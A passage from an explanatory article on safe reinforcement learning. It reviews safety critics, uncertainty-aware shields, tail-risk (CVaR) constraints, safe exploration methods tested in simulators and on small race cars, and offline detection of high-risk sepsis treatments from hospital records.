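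The abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations. The closest result is a 37% drop in CarButton1, from 9.50 with unconstrained DDPG to 6.01 with the new critic. Both older critics had a lower cost than the new one in that task. The plain critic also had a lower cost than the new one in CarButton2, where it was the only method to stay within the limit, and a slightly lower cost in FetchReach.

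The Uncertain Safety Critic's mean cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks: slightly in CarGoal2, by 20% in CarButton1 and by 26% in CarButton2, while in HalfCheetah it was twice the limit. It stayed within the limit in CarGoal1 and FetchReach. Many of the differences between the critics are small compared with the variation in the results. In CarButton1, for example, the three critics' mean costs lie within 0.44 of one another, but each has a reported spread of more than 2.

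The reward results are stronger. In CarButton2, the plain critic stayed within the limit but lost two thirds of DDPG's reward, while the new critic kept all of that reward and reduced the cost by 39%. The new critic also had the highest reward in the table in four tasks. These averages would still give little assurance to a designer who has to respect a hard limit.

Bethell and colleagues also ran a version without the refinement step. Its mean cost was higher in all six tasks, by as much as 1.70 in CarButton2, so the artificial targets appear to help despite the risk at sharp edges. In HalfCheetah, however, refinement reduced the reward from 6.64 to 3.76 as well as the cost from 0.62 to 0.20.

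### Three ways to use disagreement

Other designs from 2026 use ensembles again and differ mainly in how they turn several estimates into one decision. In the delivery example, four of the five critics estimated the danger of route B at 0.01 and one estimated it at 0.21, for a mean of 0.05.

The most cautious option is to take the highest estimate, 0.21. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that adapt to a new task from their interaction history without updating their parameters. Their shield compares the highest predicted future cost with the episode's remaining cost budget. An action within the budget keeps its full probability weight. If an action would exceed the budget by x, the shield multiplies its weight by e^(−x). If 5 units remain and three critics predict 3, 4 and 7, the excess is 2 and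 the action keeps about 14% of its weight. Using the mean prediction, 4.7, would have left the weight unchanged.

The effect depends on the units of cost. If the cost is a collision probability, it can't exceed the limit by more than 1, so even an action certain to cause a collision keeps at least 37% of its weight. To reduce that weight further, a designer would have to rescale the cost or use a hard filter. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because a hard filter is sensitive to errors in the critics, and they found that the two usually performed alike.

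The shield was tested on five tasks, some with goals and obstacles in positions that the agent hadn't encountered in training. Adding the shield to the same policy cut the simulated ant robot's mean cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised its return from 248 to 324. It cut the simulated runner's cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but reduced its return by 39%. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs at first and became safer than the unshielded one only in the second or third episode, which matters a great deal if each early accident can hurt someone. The comparison tests the whole shield, so it doesn't show how much using the highest estimate contributes.

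Using the highest of many danger estimates lets one badly trained critic rule out any action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) reduces this problem by averaging the highest few estimates in the ensemble. For route B, the two highest estimates average 0.11, just above a limit of 0.10, while the three highest average 0.077, which passes.

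Their critics predict whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for a fixed number of steps, because a bad foothold may cause a fall only several steps later. Safe and unsafe examples are stored in separate buffers, as in intrinsic fear, and this distorts the predicted probabilities in the same way. A fall many steps away counts less than an imminent one because the robot might still have recovered.

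A shield then changes the robot's action as little as possible to keep the predicted safety from falling too much. The ensemble's standard deviation scales the slack in this constraint, so the strength of the correction depends on how much the ensemble members disagree. In simulation, the method reduced falls under noisy actions, pushes and uneven terrain. Ju and colleagues found that a longer prediction horizon catches more delayed failures but makes the critic harder to train and can make the robot too cautious.

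*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) keeps the mean cost and the disagreement separate. It trains five cost critics on randomly chosen parts of the data, and the policy update adds a penalty proportional to their standard deviation. The penalty's formula comes from finance, where it gives the expected amount by which a price exceeds a reference level. With the default settings, the constant of proportionality is about 0.0022, so route B's standard deviation of 0.08 would add only about 0.0002 to its cost. The update then rescales cost and penalty together, so their ratio stays the same. Disagreement can therefore affect the policy only where it is far larger than the differences in predicted cost, and it has no effect when the Lagrange multiplier is zero.

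Hou and colleagues warn that disagreement among their five critics doesn't prove an action unsafe, because it can come from missing data or unstable training. Agreement doesn't prove an action safe either, especially since the critics share one training target. In 175 training runs on five tasks, no rival method beat BCPPO on both mean return and cost in the worst episodes. This is a modest claim, because an agent that stands still and incurs no cost would also pass this test. The critics are used only during training, so nothing checks the policy's actions when it is in use.

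### Rare severe episodes

Most of these critics learn average costs, so even one with no epistemic uncertainty can miss a serious problem. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 25 per episode. A policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100, four times the limit, in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit.

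An ensemble wouldn't reveal whether a cost that averages 10 is always 10 or occasionally 100, because critics that have all learned the average correctly agree in both cases. A Lagrange multiplier based on the mean cost doesn't respond to the difference either. When costs can't be negative, a mean of 25 is compatible with an average as high as 250 in the worst tenth of episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming measure this tail by running a trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs, a quantity called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and the reported CVaRs ranged from 110 to 455. On the task PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47 and a CVaR of 110, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) had a mean of only 19 but a CVaR of 139. Ranking the two by mean cost would therefore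 favour CPO, which had higher costs in its worst episodes. Of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, only CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean below the limit, so the study has just one measured case of the pattern in its title, a policy that is safe on average but not in its worst episodes.

One remedy is a critic that learns the whole distribution of costs. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, train such a critic and penalize the average of its upper tail. They also raise the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes:

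λ ← max(0, λ + η · (CVaR of recent episode costs − limit))

The step size is η. For the policy with costs of 0 and 100, this multiplier would rise because the worst tenth of outcomes averages 100, whereas an ordinary multiplier would fall because the mean of 10 is below 25. But the tail contains few data, which makes its average harder to estimate. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated tail average is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the typical error in the learned distribution and ε is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. This bound is about 3.2δ for the worst tenth and 10δ for the worst hundredth. Their agent had the lowest mean cost in seven of ten benchmark tasks. However, it has a single cost critic, so its penalty accounts for chance variation in costs but not for the critic's own lack of data.

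Limiting the tail of the cost distribution doesn't always work. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including a multiplier based on the worst recent episodes and a critic that learns the cost distribution. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. However, on the two simulated running and walking tasks with the worst initial tails, several methods, including an ordinary multiplier trained with a lower limit, brought the tail within the limit without reducing the return.

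Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the agent can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner, for example, can stay below a speed limit and still cover a lot of ground. In the navigation tasks, the safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to improve the worst tenth, possibly because the hazards are where the agent has to go. The delivery robot would have the same problem if every route to the ward ran through a crowd.

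## Exploring while learning, in simulators and on real robots

An agent that avoids actions it is uncertain about can remain uncertain about them indefinitely. If a guardrail rejects the loading bay because the safety critics disagree about it, the delivery robot never collects the data there that would resolve the disagreement, so the guardrail keeps rejecting the bay. But the robot can't try everything it is unsure about, because some of those actions are dangerous. Researchers call this problem safe exploration.

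Agents are commonly designed to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger. The agent adds its uncertainty about reward to the expected reward, and its uncertainty about danger to the expected danger, so unfamiliar actions look both more rewarding and more dangerous. It then takes the action with the highest upper estimate of reward among those whose upper estimate of danger is within the limit.

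Suppose the robot adds one standard deviation to each estimate, the danger limit is 0.10, and it can also drive through the loading bay slowly:

| Option | Mean reward (standard deviation) | Hopeful reward | Mean danger (standard deviation) | Upper estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quiet corridor | 10 (0.5) | 10.5 | 0.02 (0.006) | 0.026 |
| B, loading bay at normal speed | 14 (3) | 17 | 0.05 (0.08) | 0.13 |
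| B, loading bay slowly | 11 (3) | 14 | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.06 |
| C, waiting room | 12 (0.5) | 12.5 | 0.09 (0) | 0.09 |

Driving through the bay at normal speed has the highest hopeful reward, but it exceeds the danger limit. The robot therefore drives through slowly, although route C has a higher mean reward. If the slow trips earn less reward than the hopeful estimate, that estimate falls and the robot switches to C. If they bring the critics' danger estimates for normal speed to a mean of about 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper estimate falls to 0.06 and the robot can try driving at normal speed.

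A robot that is pessimistic about both reward and danger would choose C and learn nothing about the bay, while one that is optimistic about both would drive through the bay at normal speed on the first day.

This gradual progress works only if slow trips provide information about fast ones. If the bay has an oil patch that matters only above a certain speed, the slow trips could lead the critics to make confident but wrong predictions about fast trips.

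### What the theory guarantees

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent cannot certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how its environment responds. Theorists therefore start from a policy already known to be safe and study how far the agent can improve on it.

The agent may not be able to certify the best policy at first. To enlarge the set of policies it can certify, it has to collect data even where it expects little reward. Several earlier methods did this in a separate first phase that ignored reward, so their guarantees covered only the final policy's performance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines exploration and reward in one objective and bounds the reward lost during learning. According to the paper, a 2022 method by Bura and colleagues also combines optimism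 with pessimism, but is limited to small problems whose values fit in a table.

Their bound concerns cumulative regret, the total reward that the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy that satisfies the limit:

regret after N episodes ≤ constant · Γ^(7/2) · √N

Γ is the information gain, the most the data could reveal about the dynamics, and it grows with the data. If Γ were constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total loss and halve the bound on the average loss per episode. Because Γ grows, the bound on the average loss shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which is a demanding condition.

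The proof also assumes the following:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step.
- Dynamics, reward and cost change gradually as the state and action change, and the designer knows how fast they can change.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of functions, with a known bound on their complexity.
- The model's error margins contain the true dynamics with high probability.
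- The starting policy satisfies the limit under every model that is plausible before training.

The assumption of gradual change justifies moving from slow trips to fast ones. If all five assumptions hold, then with high probability the policy satisfies the limit on expected cost in every episode.

### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

Kahn and colleagues gave an early example of pessimism about danger in 2017. Their driving robot predicted the probability of a collision and added the uncertainty of that prediction to it, which made the robot slow down in unfamiliar places.

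A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose the harm from a collision grows with the square of the speed v, as impact energy does, and the robot scores each speed as v − 5 · p · v², where p is its upper estimate of the collision probability. The best speed is 1/(10p), so the robot drives at 2 metres per second in a familiar corridor with p = 0.05, and at 0.5 metres per second in an unfamiliar one where uncertainty raises p to 0.20. As the robot collects data and p falls, it speeds up under the same rule.

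*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies a related idea to a one-tenth-scale off-road car that has to drive as fast as possible without crashing or rolling over. It uses an ensemble of distributional critics, in which a crash shows up as a small chance of a very low return, rather than learning a separate danger value.

The agent pools the ensemble's predictions and maximizes their conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. If four of five critics predict a return of 100 with certainty and the fifth predicts 0 or 100 with equal probability, the pooled prediction has a 10% chance of 0 but a mean of 90. The average of its worst tenth is 0, so the agent avoids the action even though only one critic predicts any chance of 0. Averaging the worst tenth for each critic separately, then averaging those results, would give 80. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling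 never gives a higher figure than this separate calculation.

RACER also limits how fast the car can go:

1. Training starts with a low maximum speed.
2. The critics learn from the car's experience, and an extra training term makes their predictions more spread out for actions beyond the current limit.
3. The agent raises the limit when doing so would improve the average of the worst outcomes.

The car therefore makes its early mistakes at low speed. For this to work, the designer must know in advance which actions are cautious, which is easier when choosing a car's speed than in many other tasks.

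In the real trial, Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. During training, the SAC car failed four times, twice at more than 2 metres per second. The RACER car failed twice, both times at or below that speed. It also finished with faster laps, at 5.2 seconds instead of 5.9, and its average speed was 14% higher. Stachowicz and Levine claim in their introduction that RACER cut failures by more than half, but the reported reduction is exactly half, and a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance.

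The simulations in the table provide more evidence. Each entry lists the average number of failures over 250,000 training steps, then the final speed in metres per second. A failure means rolling over for the car and not staying upright for the simulated runner.

| Method | Car on flat ground | Car on bumpy ground | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 / 5.87 | 363 / 4.23 | 152 / 7.67 |
| Safety critic that filters actions | 245 / 5.91 | 265 / 3.99 | 63 / 5.12 |
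| RACER | 69 / 6.81 | 100 / 4.59 | 11 / 9.61 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 / 6.10 | 165 / 4.60 | 23 / 9.49 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 / 6.92 | 152 / 4.67 | 26 / 9.35 |

Even without accounting for epistemic uncertainty, RACER had fewer than half as many failures as SAC, so much of its advantage comes from attention to bad outcomes in general and from the speed limits. Accounting for it prevented about 40% to 50% of the remaining failures. The safety critic, a version of SQRL, was at a disadvantage here because it had to learn without SQRL's pre-training phase.

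Caution didn't reduce speed in these tests. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic can estimate the value of ordinary driving better when it has fewer crashes to fit. But performance fell sharply when the agent was so cautious that it considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or less.

Like any single score, RACER's returns mix danger with reward, so the designer can choose how much weight bad outcomes get but can't set a danger limit such as one rollover per thousand trips.

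### COX-Q and the conflict between reward and cost

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) keeps reward and cost separate. Its method, COX-Q, is off-policy, so it can learn from old data and from actions its current policy wouldn't choose. Off-policy learning needs less experience, but the policy that collects data can break the cost limit even when the learned policy satisfies it. COX-Q tries to keep both policies within the limit.

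Li and colleagues' method has five reward critics and five cost critics, each of which predicts a distribution. From these distributions it calculates an optimistic estimate of reward (the mean plus three or four standard deviations), an optimistic estimate of cost (the mean minus three standard deviations) and the mean cost. To explore, it shifts the policy's usual action by a limited distance, determining the direction first and then the distance.

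If the mean cost is below the limit, the action shifts in the direction that most increases the hopeful reward. If it is above the limit, the starting point is a combination of two gradients:

direction = g_R − λ · g_C

Here g_R is the gradient of the optimistic reward estimate with respect to the action, g_C is the corresponding gradient of the optimistic cost estimate, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The two gradients can conflict, and the combined step then improves one estimate while worsening the other.

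Suppose an action sets the agent's speed and how far it steers away from an obstacle. One more unit of speed raises the reward by 4 and the cost by 3, while one more unit of steering lowers the cost by 1 and leaves the reward unchanged. With λ = 1, the combined direction is one unit of speed and one of steering. Moving in that direction raises the reward by 4 and the cost by 2, even though the agent is already over the cost limit.

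COX-Q replaces this direction with the nearest one that neither raises the hopeful cost nor lowers the hopeful reward. If speed and steering vary equally under the policy, the corrected direction is 0.4 units of speed and 1.2 of steering. The reward still rises by 1.6, and the cost stays the same because the effects of speed and steering on it cancel.

The distance depends on the mean cost. Suppose the limit is 10, the mean cost is 6, and each unit of movement adds 2 to the cost. The agent can then move at most 2 units, even if its normal maximum is 3. If the cost is over the limit and moving would raise it further, the agent doesn't move. COX-Q also reduces the normal maximum when recent costs exceed the limit.

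This departs from the common rule because exploration uses an optimistic estimate of cost for the direction and the mean for the distance, and neither adds a margin for uncertainty. If four cost critics rate the loading bay as safe and one rates it as dangerous, their disagreement lowers the optimistic estimate. COX-Q updates the learned policy more pessimistically, by penalizing an upper estimate of cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control exploration cost while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

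### Where COX-Q's exploration helped

Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward but incur a cost above a certain speed. The main text gives a cost limit of 5 per episode and the appendix gives 25, so it is unclear how strict the test was. Over ten runs per method, COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods, which need fresh data for every update, and its training costs settled near or below the limit. The two versions with optimistic exploration had higher training costs than a version with the same critics but without that exploration, though COX-Q's restrictions kept the increase within the limit.

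In five navigation tasks with hazards, its returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, and its costs ended below the limit of 10. But the exploration method made little difference. Reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps, and a version without optimistic exploration did about as well. The critics underestimated costs early in training because costs are rare in these tasks, which left them few examples to learn from. This underestimation led to violations, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is a bigger obstacle than the exploration method.

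The third test used simulated traffic. The car had to overtake on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or do the same at a T-junction. Each method was trained once, for 512,000 steps, and then drove 2,000 test episodes. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, which estimates danger conservatively, and with a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically but doesn't limit danger while collecting data. Unsafe test episodes include those in which the car collided with something, left the road or committed a serious rule violation.

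| Scenario | Method | Unsafe test episodes | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 193 | 1 | 1,544 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 100 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 103 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 24 | 1 | 739 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 19 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 14 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 33 | 86 | 3,837 |
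| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC during training, and it rarely ran out of time. CAL had fewer unsafe training events than COX-Q in all three scenarios. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events than CAL during training and ten fewer in 2,000 test episodes. At those rates, COX-Q would have to drive 76,800 episodes after training before its safer policy made up for the extra unsafe events. That trade-off is worthwhile if training takes place in a simulator, but not on a public road. Each method was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

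None of the methods met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Each unsafe event added 10 to the cost, so the limit allowed one such event per thousand episodes, or two in the test. The best method had 14. Li and colleagues chose a limit near zero so that the car would stay in the "unsafe" region and its reward and cost gradients would conflict often.

They also gave collisions a higher cost than leaving the road, and the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding the collision. Separating danger from reward doesn't prevent such shortcuts if the agent can lower its cost by choosing one accident over another.

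Li and colleagues regard the reliability of COX-Q's uncertainty estimates as its main limitation, and suggest remedies such as randomized priors. COX-Q trains all five critics towards one shared target, which can make them agree even on unfamiliar actions. *SHAPO* needs no critic ensemble because it applies pessimism to the policy's own weights. Before each update, it finds a slightly altered policy that should perform worse, and uses that policy's gradient to improve the current one.

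### SOOPER and the safe policy in reserve

Unlike COX-Q, Wendl and colleagues' method SOOPER has a separate policy to take over when exploration becomes dangerous. SOOPER needs this prior policy from the start, but the policy can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it can be slow or clumsy as long as it satisfies the cost limit.

SOOPER learns a model of the dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks and measures their disagreement, σ. It uses the model to estimate what would happen if the agent took one exploratory action and then followed the prior policy:

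Q_prior(s,a) = expected discounted sum of (cost + λ_p · σ)

The factor λ_p sets how much danger the agent adds for each unit of uncertainty. At every step t, the agent compares the total with the limit d:

cost so far + γ^t · Q_prior(s,a) < d

If the inequality holds, the agent takes the exploratory action; otherwise, it follows the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 10, costs are not discounted and the robot has incurred a cost of 4. For the next exploratory action, the model predicts a further cost of 3 under the prior policy and adds 2 for uncertainty. The total is 9, so the robot takes the action. One step later, the cost so far is 5 and the pessimistic future cost is 6. The total of 11 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over while the robot can still expect to stay within the limit.

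Unlike the ordinary danger value Q_C, Q_prior estimates the danger of an action followed by an immediate retreat. The robot can therefore look around the loading bay door even if driving on would be dangerous, as long as the prior policy can bring it back safely.

An agent that relied on this rule alone might keep approaching the limit and having to hand over control. SOOPER discourages this during practice in the learned model:

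1. The exploratory policy practises on simulated episodes, with a reward bonus for entering places where the model is uncertain.
2. If the safety rule would hand control to the prior policy, the simulated episode ends.
3. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still have earned.

If the prior policy would earn 5 from that point and a safe exploratory route would earn 9, the agent learns to take the exploratory route and avoid the handover. The handover rule replaces the cost constraint, so the agent doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent's costs were high in both tasks where they tried this. With the early endings in place, the agent used the prior policy less and less as training continued.

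The same uncertainty σ raises both an action's practice reward and its estimated cost in the safety rule. The safety guarantee requires a very large weight λ_p on σ, because λ_p contains the factor γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n), where n is the number of state variables. With γ = 0.99 and four variables, this factor is 297. If the other factors were 1, an uncertainty of 0.01 would add about 3 to the estimated cost at every step. Wendl and colleagues varied the weight in a pole-balancing task and found that larger weights made violations less likely, with little loss of reward.

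### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

In five simulated tasks, the prior policies were trained on altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or weaker motors. For the race car, the training model omitted the interaction between the tyres and the ground, which the test model included. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It remained safe when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.

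The prior policy kept the agent safe and also helped it learn. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. Agents that started from scratch didn't solve the task within 200 episodes. Another agent started from the prior policy, but its only fallback was a braking manoeuvre, which is safe but doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal. This agent stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

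Wendl and colleagues then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second, despite delays in steering and position measurements. SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator. Over five runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward, and the average danger score stayed within the limit throughout training. Five more runs, using a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, had similar results.

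These results are better evidence about real robots than results from a simulation with artificial errors, because nobody programmed the difference between the simulator and the real car. But the neural network version doesn't satisfy all the conditions of the proof. The guarantee requires error margins that contain the true dynamics everywhere, while Wendl and colleagues found only that the ensemble's uncertainty was reliable in their tests. The prior policy also has to be safe on the real car before learning starts, so SOOPER needs an existing safe policy to improve on.

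### Satisfying the limit on every sampled model

SOOPER adds the model's uncertainty to the estimated danger even when the uncertainty is harmless. Suppose a robot is crossing an empty hall and its models disagree by half a metre about where it will stop. The disagreement increases the estimated danger, although the robot won't hit anything in either place.

SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, avoids this by drawing several dynamics models that are consistent with the data and requiring the policy's expected cost to stay below the limit on every one of them. In the empty hall, every model predicts a cost of zero, so their disagreement doesn't matter. If five models instead predict costs of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 and the limit is 8, the policy fails because of the last model, although the mean is only 5.8.

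SBSRL also explores differently from SOOPER, which adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and needs a designer to choose the bonus's size. SBSRL instead requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of uncertainty along its expected path. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a more informative policy. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, exploration ends and the agent maximizes reward within the cost limit.

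The safety guarantee requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the real dynamics. Vignola and colleagues derive a sufficient number M:

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ)))

Here δ is the allowed probability that no sample is close enough, n is the number of state variables, B bounds how far the real dynamics may differ from the prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05 and both B and φ equal to 1, the formula gives about 1,200 models for four state variables and about 109,000 for seven. The method also has to lower the cost limit slightly, because even the closest model isn't exact.

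A second theorem guarantees that, after a finite number of episodes, the agent finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a car might know how to pass an obstacle on the left, although passing on the right is faster. If every gradual change from the left route to the right one includes policies that hit the obstacle, the guarantee doesn't cover the faster route.

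Both theorems apply to Gaussian processes, which become too slow with large amounts of data. In two simulated tasks using Gaussian processes, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training. A version that applied the limit only to the average model violated it in both tasks. But these experiments used 30 samples and a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover, so they support the idea of checking several models more than they support the guarantee.

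For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues use an ensemble of just five neural networks, which they say has no formal guarantee. They compared this version with SOOPER in five simulated tasks, running each method 25 times from the same recorded data. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The two papers share four authors, so a poor implementation is unlikely to explain why SOOPER did worse. In the cart task, larger ensembles kept the cost further below the limit but slightly reduced the reward.

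The hardware trial used the same kind of race car as SOOPER's, again at 60 decisions per second. The agent first trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy and then drove 75 episodes on the real car, in each of three runs. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the average cost limit. A version that started from the same data but used only the mean of the cost critics had higher costs during training. This comparison isolates the effect of pessimism on a real machine, though with only three runs.

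The car could hit obstacles and still stay within the limit. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in a collision, and Vignola and colleagues set the limit at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, four collisions at half speed add the same cost as one at full speed. A delivery robot working among patients would need a much lower limit and probably a separate cost for any contact with a person. The car relied on a motion-capture system to track its position, and the method assumes that someone returns the car to the start after every episode.

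## Choosing sepsis treatments from hospital records

The race cars collected their own data, and after a collision someone could put the car back at the start. A program that recommends medical treatments can't experiment on patients this way, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. According to *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026), it affects more than 1.7 million adults in the United States each year and accounts for over a third of hospital deaths. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues write in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician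 learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the best strategy is uncertain and that current dosing probably harms some patients. Their program, the AI Clinician, learned a dosing policy from past records.

Hospital records contain little about the effects of treatments doctors rarely give, such as a large dose of vasopressors for someone with normal blood pressure. If a network overestimates the value of that dose, an agent in a simulator would try it, get a bad result and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't test the dose, so it keeps the wrong estimate and recommends it. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) therefore requires that the value function assign no values to actions absent from the data.

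### Dead-ends and their two value functions

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for treatments to avoid rather than for the best treatment. It defines a dead-end as a patient state from which death is certain whatever doctors do next. This resembles Massiani and colleagues' doomed states, but allows for chance in how the patient responds. A patient can enter a dead-end long before dying. The opposite is a rescue state, from which some course of treatment makes recovery certain, though a wrong treatment can remove that certainty.

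Two networks learn separately from the same records. The D-network receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its value Q_D lies between −1 and 0. The R-network receives 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so its value Q_R lies between 0 and 1. There is no discount, so a late death counts as much as an early one. Both updates assume the best available treatment at every later step:

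Q_D(s,a) ← r + max over a′ of Q_D(s′,a′)

The value −Q_D(s,a) is therefore the lowest probability of death that doctors can still achieve after giving treatment a. The ordinary danger value Q_C assumes that the agent continues with its own policy, and MaxPain assumes that it seeks harm. Q_D assumes the best care, which suits this task because a patient is in a dead-end only if even the best care can't prevent death.

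Fatemi and colleagues prove that this probability has three parts:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads straight into a dead-end, F_D is the probability of immediate death, and M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care. The danger is the sum of the three, so if they are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, the danger is 0.45.

The security condition then limits how often a policy may choose the treatment:

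π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

In the example, the limit is 55%. M_D can't be negative, so −Q_D is at least the probability of a dead-end or immediate death. If that probability is at least 80%, the policy can choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

A limit of this kind still permits bad choices, since the policy may give the treatment with 80% danger to one patient in five even when a safe alternative exists. It can also be impossible to satisfy. If there are 25 treatments and each carries a danger above 96%, the limits add up to less than 100%, but the policy's probabilities must add up to exactly 100%. For the hospital data, Fatemi and colleagues instead use thresholds to raise flags.

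If every patient either dies or recovers, the exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, so one network would be enough in theory. For example, a danger of 0.45 (Q_D = -0.45) implies a recovery value of 0.55. The R-network still serves as a check on the D-network because their errors may differ.

### Flags before death

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps. Each step had 44 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 25 possible treatments, one for each combination of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Another network compressed each patient's history into a state of 64 numbers. For testing, the researchers set aside the records of 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

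A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, the program applies the same thresholds to the median value of the 25 treatments. The definition of a dead-end is based on the best value, but with that rule one overrated treatment could leave a dangerous state unflagged.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which both networks agreed on a red flag:

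| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments, patients who died | States, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 14.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Few survivors had red flags, but the program missed most of the patients who died. Four hours before the end of their records, about 60% of the patients who died had neither a red nor a yellow flag on their state. Survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms relative to correct ones. If the 24-hour rates for treatments applied to the whole test group, the program would flag about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived.

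Lasting red flags separated patients who died from survivors more clearly. About a third of the patients who died had a flag that lasted about eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Of the patients who died, 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours, so most did not seem beyond help on arrival.

A red flag on a state means that, for at least half of the treatments, the networks estimate the lowest achievable risk of death to be at least 25%. This is well short of certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead-ends. The 25% is also not a reliable probability, because each training batch of 64 steps included two extra final steps from patients who died. This inflates the estimated danger, as the balanced batches do in intrinsic fear.

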